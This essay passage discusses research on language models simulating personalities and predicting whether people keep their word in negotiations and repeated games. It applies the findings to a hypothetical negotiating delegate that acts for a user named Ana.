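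The finding about agreeableness is weaker than it seems, because 265 of the 290 people scored high on it. Only 9 of the 116 in the hiring task scored low, too few to show much. A project that Cohen and colleagues cite gives better evidence that models exaggerate effects. It repeated 156 psychology experiments with language models and reproduced about three quarters of the main effects, but they were two to three times as large as in people. If firmness saved $600 against simulated sellers but $200 against real ones, a developer who relied on the simulation would plan for 36 real negotiations per manner when the study needs 318.

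Asking the model about its personality won't show how good the imitation is. Cohen, Su and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Big Five Personality and AI Capability Effects in LLM-Simulated Negotiation Dialogues* that an agent prompted to be highly agreeable may say it wants the best for both sides and then score low on agreeableness in a questionnaire. Likewise, Ana would need to read the transcript to find out whether her delegate is being considerate, because its own answer may not match how it behaves.

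Models also make the mistake of believing what people say they will do. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) reports how well eight models predicted the decisions of 42 Chinese students in a repeated game. Each side could cooperate or take advantage of the other, and the two could talk before every round. The models distinguished cooperation from betrayal fairly well when given only the earlier decisions. Adding the conversation did not improve their predictions overall, but it changed which rounds they got wrong.

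| Rounds in which the student said what they would do | Accuracy without the round's conversation | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 74% |
| The student kept their word | 76% | 95% |
| The student broke it | 65% | 17% |

The problem doesn't show in the overall figure because students kept their word in most rounds. The models' error was largest when a student said they would do something they hadn't yet done in that game. In those cases, the models predicted a 69 percent chance of follow-through on average, but students followed through 40 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by giving the models a record that linked each earlier statement to what the student did next, which lowered the average prediction to 40 percent.

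The models might not overestimate Ana's reliability as much as they did the students', because she has little reason to mislead her own delegate, whereas the students had a reason to mislead the other player. The result applies more directly to the seller's promises, so if the seller says "I'll have the gearbox looked at before Saturday", the delegate should ask for the receipt.

The students also behaved differently with different opponents. They cooperated in 71 percent of rounds with an agent that played an agreeable character and in 55 percent with one that played an extravert. The models predicted almost the same rate for both. Telling the models the students' personality scores only slightly improved their predictions of who would get on with whom. A profile that a delegate builds from Ana's dealings with car sellers may therefore be wrong about how she wants it to treat her landlord.

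A record of what Ana says and does would still be useful to her. Suppose she has told her delegate three times that she will hold out for $20,000, and each time has approved a higher price within a minute of seeing it. The delegate shouldn't decide by itself whether her stated limit or her approvals better reflect what she wants. It can show her the record before the next negotiation and ask whether she still wants to approve the price herself.
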